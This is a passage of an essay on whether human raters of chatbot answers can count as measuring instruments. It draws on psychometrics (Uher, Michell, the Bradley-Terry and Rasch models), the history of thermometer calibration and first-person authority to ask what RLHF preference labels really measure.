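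Guilford's argument shows that measurement can be indirect, which Uher does not dispute. A mercury thermometer is also indirect, but Uher argues that experiments can establish how mercury expands with temperature, whereas researchers simply decide which questions count as signs of a trait. In preference labelling, the Bradley-Terry formula relates the rater's choice to the underlying score. Developers can test this relation, but they more often assume it.

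The Australian psychologist Joel Michell asked the earlier question of whether the attribute is a quantity at all. A rater may find answer A more helpful than B, and B more helpful than C, even if there is no fact about which gap is larger. Helpfulness would then have an order but no amounts. Michell argued that psychologists had mostly taken the existence of amounts for granted and should treat it as a hypothesis to test. In *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* (Uher, Arnulf and colleagues, 2025), Paul Barrett similarly argues that psychology cannot achieve genuine measurement without satisfying the axioms of quantity, which are the rules that lengths and weights obey, such as the rule that two lengths laid end to end add up.

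Preference labels allow a partial test. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model places A one unit above B and B one unit above C. A should then be two units above C, so raters should choose A over C about 88% of the time. If they do so only 75% of the time, the gaps do not add up. Real data will never fit perfectly, and rejecting the model over one small deviation would rule out every error-prone instrument, so someone has to decide how much misfit is tolerable.

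Passing this test would not fully satisfy Michell, who noticed a paradox in the closely related Rasch model. If raters became perfectly consistent and always chose A over B and B over C, their choices would show the order but not the size of the gaps, because the model estimates size from how often choices vary. Removing error from these raters would therefore destroy the scale, whereas removing error from a thermometer makes it better at measuring temperature.

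A traditional reply is to use variability as the unit, so that two differences are equal if people notice them equally often. Pendrill and Petersson quote a related defence of the Rasch model, that all logits are the same length. Each logit does represent the same proportional change in odds, but it represents the same change in quality only if the model is correct.

This dispute makes no difference for some uses. A developer who generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score needs only their order. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between scores, because it weighs a gain in score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If only the order is meaningful, that trade-off has no basis in what the raters judged, even if it works well in practice.

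Paredes and Carré (2024), in *Looking for a broader mindset in psychometrics*, offer a more practical reply to Uher. They accept that psychology currently lacks the required link to reference quantities, and ask, for example, how a headache affects a person's understanding of a question about happiness. But they regard the human instrument as a challenge to work on, not a fatal flaw. Their model is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, whose scores have clear meanings agreed on by the specialists who use it. They recommend involving practitioners and respondents in designing questions, so that agreement about meaning includes the people who answer.

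Agreed meanings would help with private interpretation, the first of Uher's two breaks, but would not supply a reference quantity. The Wechsler test is also a favourable example because many of its questions have correct answers.

### When the measurand is the rater's own preference

In the examples so far, the object has been something outside the person, such as a star, a light or a false claim. If the measurand is the rater's own preference, the rater is both the instrument and the object.

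Being both the instrument and the object of measurement is not in itself contradictory. Strictly speaking, a thermometer indicates its own temperature. It can measure the air in a room because its temperature comes to match the air's, and anyone who doubts the reading can check it with a second thermometer. For preferences, there is no obvious equivalent of that second thermometer. Uher distinguishes things that several people can perceive from things that only one person can. Early experimenters on light perception could vary a lamp's brightness and compare it with what people reported, but nobody else can perceive a rater's preference and compare it with the label.

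### Why choices cannot separate consistency from strength

The problem also appears in the mathematics. Let u be how strongly a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and let b be how consistently the rater's choices follow that preference. The Bradley-Terry formula with this consistency parameter is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−bu))

Consider two raters:

| Rater | Consistency (b) | Strength (u) | Product (bu) | Chance of choosing A |
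|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, with a mild preference | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| Erratic, with a strong preference | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

Only the product bu appears in the formula, so we can't distinguish these raters from their choices, however many times they repeat them. Both will choose A about 73% of the time and repeat an earlier choice about 61% of the time. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because doubling b and halving every u leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

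With more pairs, we can compare the strengths of a single rater's preferences. If the steady rater also chooses C over D 88% of the time, the product for that pair is 2. This rater's preference for C over D is then twice as strong as the preference for A over B, provided the rater is equally consistent on both pairs. The ratio is meaningful even though neither strength has an absolute size.

The missing information matters when raters disagree. Suppose the steady rater prefers A and the erratic rater prefers B, each with a 73% chance of choosing their favourite. Their pooled labels will split evenly, and the Bradley-Terry model will score the two answers equally. In the table, however, the erratic rater cares four times as much, so a developer maximising total satisfaction should choose B. If the two raters swapped both consistency and strength of preference, the developer should choose A,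 but the labels would still split evenly. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility.

Developers can separate a rater's consistency from the strength of their preference by assuming that all raters have the same preference, u. Suppose one rater chooses A 73% of the time and another chooses it 88% of the time, which makes the product of consistency and preference 1 for the first rater and 2 for the second. The labels fit equally well whether the second rater has the same preference and is twice as consistent, or is equally consistent and prefers A twice as strongly.

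The consistency parameters described earlier rely on the shared-preference assumption. So does standard RLHF practice, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes as treating disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference function. The assumption makes sense if raters are judging the same external fact, such as whether a date is correct. It cannot show that raters measure their own preferences well, because it already treats them as all measuring the same thing.

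Other evidence can help a little. If a rater chooses gibberish over a sensible answer on 5% of test pairs, about 5% of that rater's other labels may be slips. This measures inattention, but not how much the rater wavers between two good answers. Developers could also ask raters how strong their preference is, time their choices, or see how much pay they would give up to receive answer A. Each method needs another assumption, such as that raters use the scale in the same way, think at the same speed or value money equally.

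One could also deny that strength means anything beyond the product bu. The two raters in the table would then have equally strong preferences by definition. This definition is enough to predict their choices, but the developer could no longer use the labels to argue that one rater would gain more than the other from getting what they prefer.

### How scientists calibrated the first thermometers

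Scientists can sometimes overcome a lack of independent checks. To read temperature from a column of mercury, they had to know how mercury expands as it warms, but to find that out by experiment, they needed a thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang has studied how they solved this circular problem, and Uher uses the case to explain what psychology would have to achieve.

Scientists began by provisionally assuming that a liquid or gas expands evenly with temperature. They tried different substances under controlled conditions and looked for the ones that gave consistent readings. Water is a poor candidate because it shrinks as it warms from 0 °C to 4 °C. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well. Physicists later redefined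 temperature in terms of the average energy of moving particles, which helped explain why some substances make good thermometers.

At each step, scientists used imperfect instruments to improve the theory, then used the improved theory to build better instruments. The philosopher Eran Tal treats calibration as a form of modelling, in which scientists model the whole procedure, including its likely errors, and adjust the model until it fits the readings.

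The Dawid-Skene method similarly refines its estimates of the labels and the raters' error rates together. But agreement among thermometers was informative because glass, mercury and air have different sources of error. Raters who all favour long answers have the same source of error, so their agreement is less informative.

A better calibration would use a different kind of evidence. If the question is how to fix a dripping tap, developers can check whether the tap still drips after people follow each answer. For the rater's own preference, they could check whether the rater chooses the same kind of answer a week later, keeps using a model that gives such answers, or repeatedly asks it to write less. None of these measures the preference perfectly, but if they usually agree, a lasting preference is a better explanation than coincidence. Scientists had little more than this kind of agreement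 to support their temperature measurements before they had a theory of heat.

Uher would object that the comparison is too generous. Mercury expands in the same way every time, but people remember, learn and change their minds, so a repeated question isn't quite the same question. This limits how long a calibration lasts and how many people it covers. Calibration is still possible, since astronomers faced a milder version of the problem. In 1869 Rogers, in *Variability of Personal Equation*, used about 8,000 observations of artificial stars to study how an observer's error changed, partly because astronomers often measured longitude and personal equations at quite different times.

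### Does the rater have the last word?

If someone says they prefer the shorter answer, it would usually be odd to tell them they are mistaken. Philosophers call the special standing people have in reporting their own attitudes "first-person authority", and they disagree about its source.

On one view, people can observe their own minds better than anyone else can. A rater is then an instrument that measures itself, more accurate than an outsider but still capable of error. The philosopher Richard Moran has developed another view, that people often settle their attitudes by thinking about reasons. Gareth Evans had earlier observed that someone asked whether they believe there will be a third world war thinks about the world, not about their own mind. Likewise, a rater asked for a preference rereads the two answers. On this view, the rater's authority is more like a decision-maker's than a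 witness's.

If the rater is observing a preference they already have, the label is a reading of it and can be wrong. If the rater is still making up their mind, the label partly determines the preference, and there may be no earlier one for it to match. In either case, the preference may soon change.

First-person authority is also limited. It covers what raters think of an answer but not the label they record, so a rater who pressed the wrong button can correct the label. It doesn't extend to why they like an answer, as the experiments with identical stockings and swapped answers suggest. It doesn't extend to what they will like later either, since someone who enjoys a flattering chatbot today may be tired of it in a month. And a rater who knows exactly how much they like an answer still cannot know whether their 4 out of 5 means the same as another person's.

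### When asking changes the answer

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before developers decide how to combine labels, they must establish whether the labels record preferences at all. Even when a label records a lasting preference, the question itself may have created that preference.

Physical instruments can also change what they measure. Suppose a cup holds 90 grams of water at 60 °C, and someone puts in a 20 °C thermometer that absorbs as much heat as 10 grams of water would. Both will settle at 56 °C. The thermometer correctly shows the water's current temperature, but this is four degrees below the original. Anyone who knows the masses and the thermometer's starting temperature can calculate the water's original temperature.

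Nobody has an equivalent formula for how a question affects a rater's opinion. A rater who had never thought about whether chatbots should use headings may form a lasting opinion while comparing two answers. The label can accurately record that new opinion and still be a poor guide to what other users want, since most of them will never see the two answers side by side.

Developers could run an experiment to estimate how much comparing answers changes raters' preferences. They would randomly choose half of a group to compare pairs of answers written in two styles, and a week later have the whole group use a chatbot that offers both styles. If the people who had compared answers behaved differently from the rest, the comparison had changed their preferences or at least their habits. If the two halves behaved alike and the labels predicted which style people used, it would be more plausible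 that the labels had recorded preferences people already had.

### Fact, quality and taste

A rater comparing two answers about how to fix a dripping tap might be judging whether each one says to turn off the water first, which one explains the repair better, or which one has the more pleasant tone. Each of these judgements supports a different conclusion.

The first is a judgement of fact, and the case for raters as instruments is strong here. Anyone can reread the answer and check it. Developers can also plant errors, as Christie built artificial stars, and measure how often each rater misses them. Uher's objections have little force because raters are classifying and counting things that other people can inspect. But the calibration applies only to errors like the planted ones, so a rater who reliably spots a missing safety step may still miss a false claim about water pressure.

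Judgements of quality are in between. Developers can define a good explanation in detail and agree on reference examples, which would make labels comparable, as the standard observer does for colours. The labels would then measure quality as defined, though other people could still argue that the definition was wrong. Saying that one answer is better than another needs less support than saying that it is better by twice as much as a third answer is, because the second claim requires evidence that the gaps add up. For practical advice, developers can also check the definition against results, such as how many people managed to mend the tap.

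A rater judging a matter of taste is both the instrument and the object of measurement. Developers can infer from a rater's repeated choices which tone that person tends to prefer and, if the rater is equally consistent throughout, which of their preferences are stronger, but they cannot infer whether one person cares more than another. They also cannot calibrate the rater against a reference label, because a rater who dislikes the reference tone has not made a mistake.

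Developers can measure quite reliably how many people choose each answer. If 600 people in a random sample of 1,000 choose the friendlier answer, the 60% is a count of individual choices, and calculating it doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel. In such a poll, each rater is part of the object of measurement, and the instrument is the question together with the sampling method. The result describes what people choose when shown those two answers, but developers need evidence from outside the poll to know whether it also describes what people want from a chatbot.
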